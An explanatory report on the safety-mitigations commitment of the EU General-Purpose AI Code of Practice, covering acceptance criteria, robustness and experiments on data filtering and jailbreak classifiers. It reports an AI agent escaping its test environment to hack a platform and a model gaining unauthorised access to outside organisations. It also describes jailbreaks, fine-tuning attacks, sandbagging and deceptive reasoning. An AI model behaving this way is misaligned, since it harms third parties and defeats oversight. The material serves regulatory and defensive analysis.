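# The Safety Mitigations Commitment in the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

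## What Commitment 5 says and where it stands in the Code

Commitment 5 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers safety mitigations. These are measures that make an advanced AI model less dangerous, such as filtering its training data, training it to refuse certain requests, or limiting who may use it. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter (a Signatory) commits to "implementing appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle" so that its model's systemic risks are acceptable.

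A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is one that can do many different tasks. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines "systemic risk" as a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives several examples: cyber offence, harmful manipulation of people, humans losing control of an AI, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

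*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out Commitment 5 in one sentence, followed by a single Measure, 5.1. The sentence commits providers to appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's lifecycle, with the goal of keeping risk acceptable. Measure 5.1 adds that the mitigations must be robust enough to withstand people who try to defeat them, given how the provider releases the model, and ends with a list of eight examples. The terms "state of the art" and "proportionate" do not appear in the commitment's sentence, but both ideas apply through other parts of the chapter.

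### The duty in the AI Act and the status of the Code

Commitment 5 is based on Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The commitment addresses the duty to mitigate. The Article lists no mitigations and does not specify how much risk may remain once a provider has applied them.

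Recital 114 of the Act also calls on providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously and to take appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law that guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves.) The commitment adopts both ideas, and the chapter's first recital makes clear that the lifecycle includes development both before and after a model reaches the market.

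Following the Code is one way for a provider to show that it meets these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared and that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as adequate. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but the Code's stated objectives note that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance through other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

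Following Commitment 5 closely does not guarantee compliance with Article 55, and a company can comply with Article 55 without signing the Code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code still informs how the Commission judges the alternative approaches non-signatories choose.

### From identifying a risk to mitigating it

Mitigation comes at the end of a longer process. A Signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models and outlines the mitigations each level of risk will require. Measure 1.2 then sets out four steps for each model.

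1. The Signatory identifies the systemic risks. Four go on every list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Signatory looks for others by working through broader types of risk, information about similar models and past incidents, and it writes scenarios for each risk it finds.
2. It analyses each risk. This means gathering outside evidence, testing the model, modelling how harm could come about, and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a word such as "critical" or a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros.
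3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the answer is no, it implements safety mitigations under Commitment 5, security mitigations under Commitment 6, or both, and goes back to the first step.

Under Measure 4.2, the Signatory may continue developing the model, offering it on the market or using it only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess the risks again. Implementing every mitigation listed in Measure 5.1 therefore does not by itself satisfy the commitment, and a provider that did so could still have to keep its model off the market.

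The Signatory must carry out the full process at least once before the model goes on the market. It repeats the process when it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable models. Between these rounds, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or access for more users, and adjusts its mitigations based on the results.

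Read literally, step four puts mitigation after a negative decision, but other provisions imply that some mitigations are already in place when the Signatory decides. The Model Report, which the Signatory gives the AI Office for each model, must compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The sensible reading is that the Signatory's first assessment includes refusal training and filters, and that step four addresses the risk that remains.

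### Acceptance criteria, tiers and the safety margin

The loop depends on what counts as "acceptable", which the Code does not quantify. Under Measure 4.1, each Signatory sets its own criteria in advance and justifies them in its Framework.

The standard criterion is a systemic risk tier, a measurable level that must be defined in terms of the model's capabilities. The definition may also include the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. A Signatory may use other kinds of criteria only where tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four risks on every Signatory's list.

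Providers must also add a safety margin to the criteria. Suppose a provider sets two tiers for biological risk. A model in the lower tier can help a trained biologist with routine work, and the provider considers this acceptable as long as filters screen inputs and outputs. A model in the upper tier could help a novice do serious harm, and the provider would release it only to vetted users. A new model then scores just below the upper tier. Based on the score alone, filters would be enough. But the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, later improvements may raise that ability, and users may find a way around the filters. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to account for all three kinds of error, which concern the assessment, the sources of the risk and the effectiveness of the mitigations, respectively. With a reasonable margin, the provider would treat this model as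 if it had reached the upper tier.

Martino Lena (2026) criticizes the provider's freedom to draw these lines in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She argues that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. She adds that nobody compels providers to disclose, as decisions, their views on what "safe" means or when to stop testing.

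That second charge is somewhat overstated for Signatories. They must explain how their criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and they must give the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of its confirmation. The Model Report must give a detailed justification, including the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Measure 10.1 also requires Signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that the AI Office can request them.

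Comparing providers is the harder problem, because two of them can set their tiers in different places, test in different ways and each have a reasonable argument for doing so. GovAI reports this difficulty for biological risk, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between providers. This matters for Commitment 5 because a provider that sets lenient tiers will have to implement fewer mitigations. The main limit in the text is that the tiers, like the mitigations, must be "appropriate", which the glossary ties to what is suitable and necessary for dealing with systemic risk.

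### Safety, security and governance

Commitment 5 covers what a model does and who may legitimately use it. Commitment 6 covers theft of the model, unauthorised access to it and unauthorised release. A safety mitigation has failed if a customer gets a model to give dangerous instructions. An intruder copying the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a failure of a security mitigation. The two depend on each other in practice, since a thief with the parameters can run the model without the provider's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

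The two commitments also differ in scope. Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can already download, and it stops applying once a provider publishes the model's parameters. Commitment 5 has neither exception. A provider that publishes its parameters no longer has to protect them from theft, but it must still keep the model's systemic risks acceptable, even though it cannot control the copies.

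Governance mitigations determine who in the company is responsible for a risk, who checks that person's work, and whether staff can object. The chapter covers most of this in Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. These arrangements make a company more likely to choose its safety mitigations well and keep them running, but they do not replace those mitigations. When a risk turns out to be unacceptable, step four of the process lists only the measures in Commitments 5 and 6.

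### Signatories and enforcement as of December 2026

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the smaller firms on the list may have no model with systemic risk, in which case the chapter is optional for them. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Article 55 still applies to these non-signatories if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

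The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market on or after that date, but the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out its powers. The Office may request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures that reduce risk. In serious cases it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office says it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Its resources are modest, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

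The text of the Code has not changed since July 2025. The AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, moved the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators,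 how companies use outside safety recommendations, and monitoring of models after release. Most of these topics fall under Commitment 6 and the chapter's rules on assessment. Only the last comes close to Commitment 5, which lists monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs among its examples. Up to early December, the only enforcement reported was requests of this kind. A provider that leaves one unanswered risks a second request and then a fine.

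*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that two of the recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

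Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing, so it does not cover incidents of this kind. But Article 55(1) refers to systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Commitment 5 also supports the broader reading, since its Signatories promised mitigations along the entire lifecycle, which the chapter defines to include development before release. A voluntary code cannot extend the Act, however, so if the lawyers are right, the AI Office probably could not fine a Signatory for breaking that promise during testing.

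## What makes a mitigation "appropriate": the state of the art and proportion to the risk

Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" mitigations, so whether a Signatory has kept it depends mostly on what that word means. The Code's glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either.

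A mitigation is suitable if it reduces the risk in question. A filter that blocks requests for nerve agent recipes is suitable for chemical risk, but it does nothing to stop a model from hiding its abilities during a test. "Necessary" is more ambiguous. EU courts also ask whether a public measure is suitable and necessary when they decide whether it is proportionate, and a measure is not necessary if a less burdensome one would work equally well. On that reading, providers would not have to add filters that bring no further benefit. In everyday use, though, a necessary mitigation is one the provider cannot do without, so the provider would have to implement it.

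The two readings rarely conflict, since a provider must make the risk acceptable but need not go further. When they do, recital (i) seems to support the more demanding one, because under it Signatories interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

Measure 5.1 introduces its robustness requirement with the word "including", and under the glossary whatever follows that word is a minimum. A mitigation that attackers can easily defeat is therefore not appropriate, even if many providers use it.

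### What providers accept as best practice

The Code defines best practice as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. Whether a method qualifies therefore depends on providers accepting it, regardless of how good it is or what outside researchers think of it. The definition covers all such providers, so Meta's practices can count even though Meta has not signed the Code.

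The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which the final text places beyond best practice. The standard therefore changes as the field advances. Suppose a university lab finds a better way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The method may be at the forefront while few companies use it. Once they all accept it as the best available, it becomes best practice, and a provider that needs the state of the art has to look for something newer.

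Reading what providers publish is one way to establish what they accept. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched safety frameworks, model cards (the reports that accompany a new model) and other documents from over a dozen companies for passages matching each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. They found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most measures.

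This is good evidence that the measures had precedents in the industry, but weaker evidence that they were best practice in the glossary's sense, because a company can report filtering its model's outputs without accepting filtering as the best method. The study also makes no claim about legal compliance, and the third draft had sixteen safety and security commitments, while the final text has ten.

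Newer comparisons include *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It compares the policies of twelve companies and refers to the Code. It also gives a sense of how acceptance of such policies has spread. The first companies published them in September 2023, sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined them since. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight companies' policies with measures from the Code, but it covers decision-making and responsibility, and so has little on filters or refusal training. Its companion table, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), records no public safety framework for three of the eight (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), so comparing published policies does not work for companies like these.

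Providers may also describe their own practice in the Code's terms, as OpenAI did shortly before enforcement began (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

### When best practice is not enough

Measures 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, which cover testing the model, modelling the risk and estimating it, each require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Measure 5.1 requires only that mitigations be appropriate. Article 55(1) of the AI Act makes a similar distinction (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Point (a) requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", while point (b), on assessing and mitigating risks, does not use the phrase.

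A Signatory therefore breaks the Code outright if it tests its model with outdated methods, but it may still comply if it uses an older mitigation that works. This makes some sense, because the AI Office can judge a mitigation by its results, but only if the provider has measured them well.

The state of the art bears on Commitment 5 mainly through recital (a), in which Signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The word "often" allows for exceptions, and the recital guides interpretation of the commitments but does not create a new one.

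The exception for less advanced methods is narrow, however. A filter that leaves a small, acceptable risk has not conclusively ruled that risk out, so the recital, read literally, would still steer the provider towards the state of the art. The wording fits assessment better than mitigation, because a simple test may conclusively show that a weak model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but few filters can offer that certainty. For mitigations, the recital probably works as a presumption in favour of the state of the art. A provider that relies on older methods should expect to explain why they are enough, which gets harder as the risk grows.

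The state of the art also affects mitigations indirectly, because Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, and the Framework must outline the mitigations for each systemic risk tier. A Framework with only outdated mitigations for its highest tier would be unlikely to meet that standard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, interprets Commitment 1 as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. METR adds that it does not believe the template is state-of-the-art.

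No official list settles what qualifies. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to identify the state of the art or resolve competing claims about it. (One of them, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the chapter.) They argue that scholars, civil society and independent experts should establish it together with providers, through scientific debate. They propose three tests:

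- **Availability:** providers can feasibly adopt the measure now.
- **Proportionality:** its effectiveness justifies its burden.
- **Verifiability:** outsiders can check the claims made for it.

The Future Society (2026), a think tank that helped produce the memo, reasons in a summary under the same title that if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, acceptance by providers cannot validate it. This follows quite naturally from the glossary, but the three tests are a proposal that the AI Office does not have to use.

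### Proportion to the risk

Under recital (c), the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks "should be proportionate to the risks". This principle comes from Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, which deals with the content of codes of practice. The recital applies it to the degree of scrutiny, particularly how detailed a provider's documentation and reports must be. Nothing in the recital allows a provider to leave a risk unacceptable because the mitigation is expensive.

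A company's size matters much less. Recital (h) calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, and the chapter lets them give less detail in their Model Reports, but Measure 5.1 does not relax its requirements for them.

Proportionality comes mainly from the commitment's aim. Mitigations must make the risk acceptable, so a more dangerous model generally needs more of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article, likewise interprets the Code as calling for safety measures proportionate to the risks a provider has identified.

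METR's template illustrates this with an example tier for cyber offence, which covers models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced cyber abilities. Models below the tier would not require that check. METR warns that its example mitigations may not be sufficient for their tiers.

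General principles of EU law support the same conclusion. The European Commission's published analysis of Commitment 8 considers proportionality alongside *effet utile*, the principle of interpreting EU law so that it achieves its purpose. Under Commitment 5, a provider could cite proportionality to argue against a redundant filter, but *effet utile* would mean that it could not drop a filter it needs to make the risk acceptable.

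Mitigations can also make a model less useful. A model that refused every question about viruses would be safer, but useless to a vaccine researcher. Recital (f) therefore encourages targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and it acknowledges that these take more technical effort. Under the same recital, if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, its method should count as advancing the state of the art.

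Signatories have this discretion, but Measure 10.1 requires them to record why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method. They must also keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. In the Model Report, they must explain how the mitigations fulfil Measure 5.1 and what their limitations are.

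### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a provider has a capability tier for chemical risk and, alongside it, a limit on how often the model may fail. It accepts at most 1 dangerous answer per 1,000 attempts to get one. (All the figures here are invented, and the Code sets no such limit.)

With one filter in place, tests show 0.4 dangerous answers per 1,000 attempts. That is below the limit, but the provider must add a safety margin and has chosen to multiply its test results by 3. This gives 1.2, which is above the limit, so the risk is not acceptable. The provider adds a second filter, and the rate falls to 0.2. Multiplying by 3 now gives 0.6, so the risk is acceptable by this criterion.

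The second filter is suitable because it halves the rate. Without it the model would exceed the limit, so it is necessary unless the provider finds another way to get below the limit. A third filter would be optional. If both filters are old technology, recital (a) still gives the provider reason to record why they are good enough.

The outcome depends heavily on the margin. With a factor of 2, the first result would have been 0.8, and the provider could have released the model with one filter. The outcome also depends on the number of tests. If the rate of 0.4 came from 4 dangerous answers in 10,000 attempts, its 95 percent confidence interval would extend to about 1.0 per 1,000. Chance alone could then account for most of the factor of 3, leaving little margin for new attacks or later improvements in the model's abilities.

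### Three hard cases

Some models may pose an acceptable risk with no mitigations. This could become common, because the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. Many of them would presumably be much less capable than the most advanced models.

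The text of Commitment 5 has no exception for models whose risk is already acceptable. But under the glossary, a mitigation is "appropriate" only if it is necessary, so the sensible reading is that the provider need not add any. The provider must still assess the model, justify its conclusion and watch for changes that could make the risk unacceptable, such as users connecting the model to more powerful tools.

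In other cases, a simple mitigation is enough. For example, a provider might have a model that could help a malicious novice with biology, but offer it only to a dozen hospitals it has vetted. Restricting access requires no research breakthrough, but it may reduce the risk more than an advanced filter on a public chatbot would. Measure 5.1 supports this approach because it requires providers to take their release and distribution strategy into account. The provider would need to reassess the risk before opening the model to the public, because vetting would no longer limit who could use it.

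If a risk remains unacceptable even with state-of-the-art mitigations, Measure 4.2 still bars the provider from proceeding. The provider can hold the model back, release it more narrowly if that makes the risk acceptable, or develop better mitigations. The glossary's reference to more innovative methods is most relevant to this last option.

The provider could also try to loosen its acceptance criteria. The Code does not forbid this, but the new criteria must still be appropriate. The provider would have to explain the change in its Framework's changelog, which the AI Office would see.

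### Do providers set their own standard?

Like Martino Lena, Henry Papadatos, who contributed feedback to the Code, objects to providers' freedom to define acceptable risk. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he contrasts this freedom with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours.

Writing about the drafts, Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act largely lets the developers who create systemic risk determine what counts as systemic risk. Because they have most of the expertise, they may be able to narrow the concept to risks they can quantify and model. He worries that the result is self-regulation presented as compliance.

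The objection is strongest against the acceptance criteria. In the invented example, the provider chose the limit and the margin, and with a slightly smaller margin it would not have needed a filter. The objection is weaker against the mitigations themselves. Providers collectively determine best practice, so if they all became lax, best practice would too, but a lax mitigation would still have to be suitable, necessary and robust, and common use does not make it any of these.

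Defenders reply that fixed rules become outdated. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the European think tank interface, describes a dilemma in which overly specific rules are obsolete before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. Eder and colleagues similarly defend terms like "state of the art" because what these terms require can change with the technology.

Carey gives the example of fishing nets. The EU once regulated their mesh size so that small fish could escape, on the scientific premise that this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned the practice because removing the large fish left a poorer genetic stock. The Act's computing threshold may be becoming outdated in the same way. Papadatos accepts that regulators cannot yet set sound thresholds for every risk, though he wants future rules to work towards them.

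The AI Office can also use its enforcement powers to contest the provider's justification, so the provider's judgment is not final. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office has held informal dialogues with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess and mitigate risk. It also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission says is meant to keep the Code's application coherent.

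This answers the objection only if the AI Office can judge for itself what limit, margin or filter would be reasonable. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended 100 staff for its safety unit, compared with the 36 that Stan reported for the evaluation unit.

Two proposals would make it easier for the AI Office to challenge a provider's choices. The Future Society recommends that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, which would show how each provider made those choices without prescribing them. The register would probably be more useful for Commitment 5, because the AI Office could compare a provider's mitigation with a specific alternative. The taxonomy would be more useful for comparing limits and margins, where providers have the most freedom.

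## The eight examples and the requirement of robustness

The binding part of Measure 5.1 is its first sentence, which requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". This is a minimum, so a Signatory cannot trade robustness for some other advantage. The Measure names two kinds of pressure, jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the finished model further to remove its safeguards.

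Measure 5.1 calls the eight mitigations "examples" and joins them with "and/or", so none of them is compulsory and a Signatory may use a method that is not on the list. The chapter is stricter elsewhere. Measure 3.5 requires Signatories to take its examples of monitoring methods into account, and a Signatory that departs from a listed security mitigation must achieve the same objective in another way. Measure 5.1 has neither rule, so a Signatory that never filters its training data complies if its other mitigations are robust and make the risk acceptable.

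The Code does not define "sufficiently" robust. METR suggests one standard in its template for developers, though signatories may choose a different test. Before releasing a model that could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, the developer would have to verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming (paid attempts to defeat the safeguards) cannot produce a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most dangerous questions in a field.

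### What the eight mitigations do

The first example, filtering training data, takes place earliest in a model's development. For instance, the Code mentions removing data that could teach a model to write out reasoning that does not match how it reached its answer. Providers also filter data to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how well the filtering works.

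The third example, changing the model's behaviour, usually comes after this initial training. The provider fine-tunes the model to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully. This is routine for commercial chatbots, but weak on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an Anthropic model refused only 14 percent of a set of jailbreaks without additional filters, and over 95 percent with filters.

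Those filters belong to the second example, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, which applies while people use the model. Providers routinely use filters to block dangerous exchanges as they happen. They also routinely monitor for suspicious patterns over time, so that they can ban an account or alert the police.

The fourth example, staging access, applies at release. A provider may admit only vetted users at first, widen access as monitoring shows how people use the model, or withhold the parameters for a time. This is also established practice. METR's template includes a variant in which anyone may use the service, but questions about chemistry and biology from unverified users go to a weaker model.

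Under the fifth example, the provider offers tools that other actors can use to reduce the risk. In August 2026 the French Signatory Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that other developers can download and run as a filter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026), developers write their own policy as a question in ordinary language and the model outputs yes or no. Such tools already work, but they reduce systemic risk only if the companies building on a model adopt them.

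The last three examples are mostly still research:

- **Quantitative safety guarantees (example 6).** Testing shows how often a model failed in the cases someone tried. A guarantee would put a limit on how often it can fail, including in cases nobody tried. For general-purpose models this remains a goal, because the range of possible inputs is too large to check one by one.
- **Safe ecosystems of AI agents (example 7).** Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, often dealing with other agents. The Code mentions ways to identify which model is acting, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Agents themselves are in wide use, but shared arrangements of this kind seem much less developed.
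- **Other emerging mitigations (example 8).** The Code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning (the steps a model writes out before it answers) and defences against a model that tries to subvert its other mitigations. Companies can already monitor written reasoning. It is less clear how far they can trust it, since a model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. METR's template therefore tells developers to avoid training the reasoning itself to appear aligned.

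### An experiment on filtering training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learns dangerous biology is harder to misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They used the full dataset for one model, and for others they first removed text related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. The first kept any document with fewer than two flagged terms from a keyword list, which was over 90 percent of documents. The second ran the rest through a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and removed those classified as risky. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more flagged terms.

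They tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after the initial training usually fail within several hundred steps, and often sooner. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopaedia text, so a customer could disable it by accident while adapting the model for ordinary work.

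This is strong evidence that filtering can survive changes to a model, but the attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could use far more computing power. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood supplied information and fine-tuning together. Under Recital (b) of the chapter, Signatories should consider the software around a model, so a provider that connects a filtered model to a search engine should not rely on tests of the model alone.

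The models were also small. Training one took about 2 × 10^22 computing operations by the usual rule of thumb, less than 1/400 of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A much larger model may infer some of the missing knowledge from the text that remains. Filtering probably suits biology better than cyber offence, where the dangerous skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

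The weakness with supplied information could even be useful when a model runs on the provider's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. With that access, a vaccine researcher would get help unavailable to other users.

### An experiment on filtering inputs and outputs

Filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. The 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to reduce both the extra computation and the refusals without making the filter easier to defeat. They compared four designs, all meant to block content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

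| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the output together with the input | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe inside the model, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

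The probe in the last design is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It checked every exchange and passed about 5.5 percent to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores to decide whether to block.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get this design to give detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

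The savings are large and fairly certain. The last design costs about a twenty-ninth as much to run as the first, and it refuses one real query in 2,000. The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the last design were no better than the first, the red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts on average, and they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. (This treats the attempts as independent, which they were not quite.)

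Expert red-teamers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The evidence therefore supports relying on such filters more against amateurs than against well-resourced experts. All the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which sells these models, but government institutes in the UK and the US also red-teamed versions of the system.

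### When users can download the model

Measure 5.1 ties robustness to the model's "release and distribution strategy". The main distinction is between a model that stays on the provider's servers, which people use through an app or a programming interface, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

A provider that offers its model through an interface can use all eight kinds of mitigation, and can repair a filter overnight or close an account. Someone who downloads the parameters runs a private copy and can change it, which leaves the provider with far fewer of the eight.

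| Example in Measure 5.1 | What remains when users can alter the model |
|---|---|
| 1. Filtering training data | Most of the effect, until someone teaches the model the missing knowledge or supplies it in the prompt |
| 2. Monitoring and filtering | Only filters that users choose to run; the provider cannot see the traffic |
| 3. Training the model to refuse | The refusals, until someone fine-tunes them away |
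| 4. Staging access | Nothing after the parameters are public, though a delay before release can still help |
| 5. Tools for other actors | The tools, for those who want them |
| 6. Quantitative guarantees | Nothing certain, unless the guarantee also covers altered versions |
| 7. Safe ecosystems of agents | Protections run by others; users may remove the model's own identification |
| 8. Transparency into reasoning | Users can read the reasoning, but the provider cannot monitor it |

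Data filtering is the only method in routine use that remains reasonably robust. This is a problem for providers of open-weight models because Commitment 5 applies to them in full. Refusal training that is robust enough behind an interface with good filters may be far too weak in a model that users can download. The provider also cannot recall downloaded copies if it later finds it misjudged the risk, so it needs more confidence before release than a competitor that can switch its model off.

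The Code does not prohibit open release. A provider can release the parameters of a model whose abilities pose an acceptable risk even without safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues stress the benefits of open models for researchers, including transparency and less dependence on a few companies. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, the provider would have to show that the mitigations that still work after release are enough, or keep the parameters private. METR's template rules out releasing the parameters of any model in its chemical and biological tier.

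Staged release is a partial compromise. A provider can first offer the model through an interface, learn how people misuse it, and then decide whether to release the parameters. This improves the decision but does not protect copies of the parameters once they are released.

Some providers let customers alter a model even through an interface, by fine-tuning it on the provider's servers. The provider can at least inspect the training data and check who the customer is. METR's template suggests identity checks where the data could substantially increase the model's abilities in chemistry or biology.

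### Testing whether the mitigations work

Appendix 3.3 requires Signatories to test how effective their safety mitigations are, including under adversarial pressure. The more a Signatory relies on a mitigation to justify accepting a risk, the broader and deeper the tests of that mitigation must be. For example, an output filter needs intensive testing if the model would be dangerous without it, but a lighter test may do if the model has little dangerous ability to begin with.

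The testing techniques must be at least state of the art and take into account how far the mitigation works as planned, how far people have circumvented, deactivated or subverted it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

Anthropic's classifiers illustrate all three. During the 2025 tests, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed this error because the fault was in the system around it.

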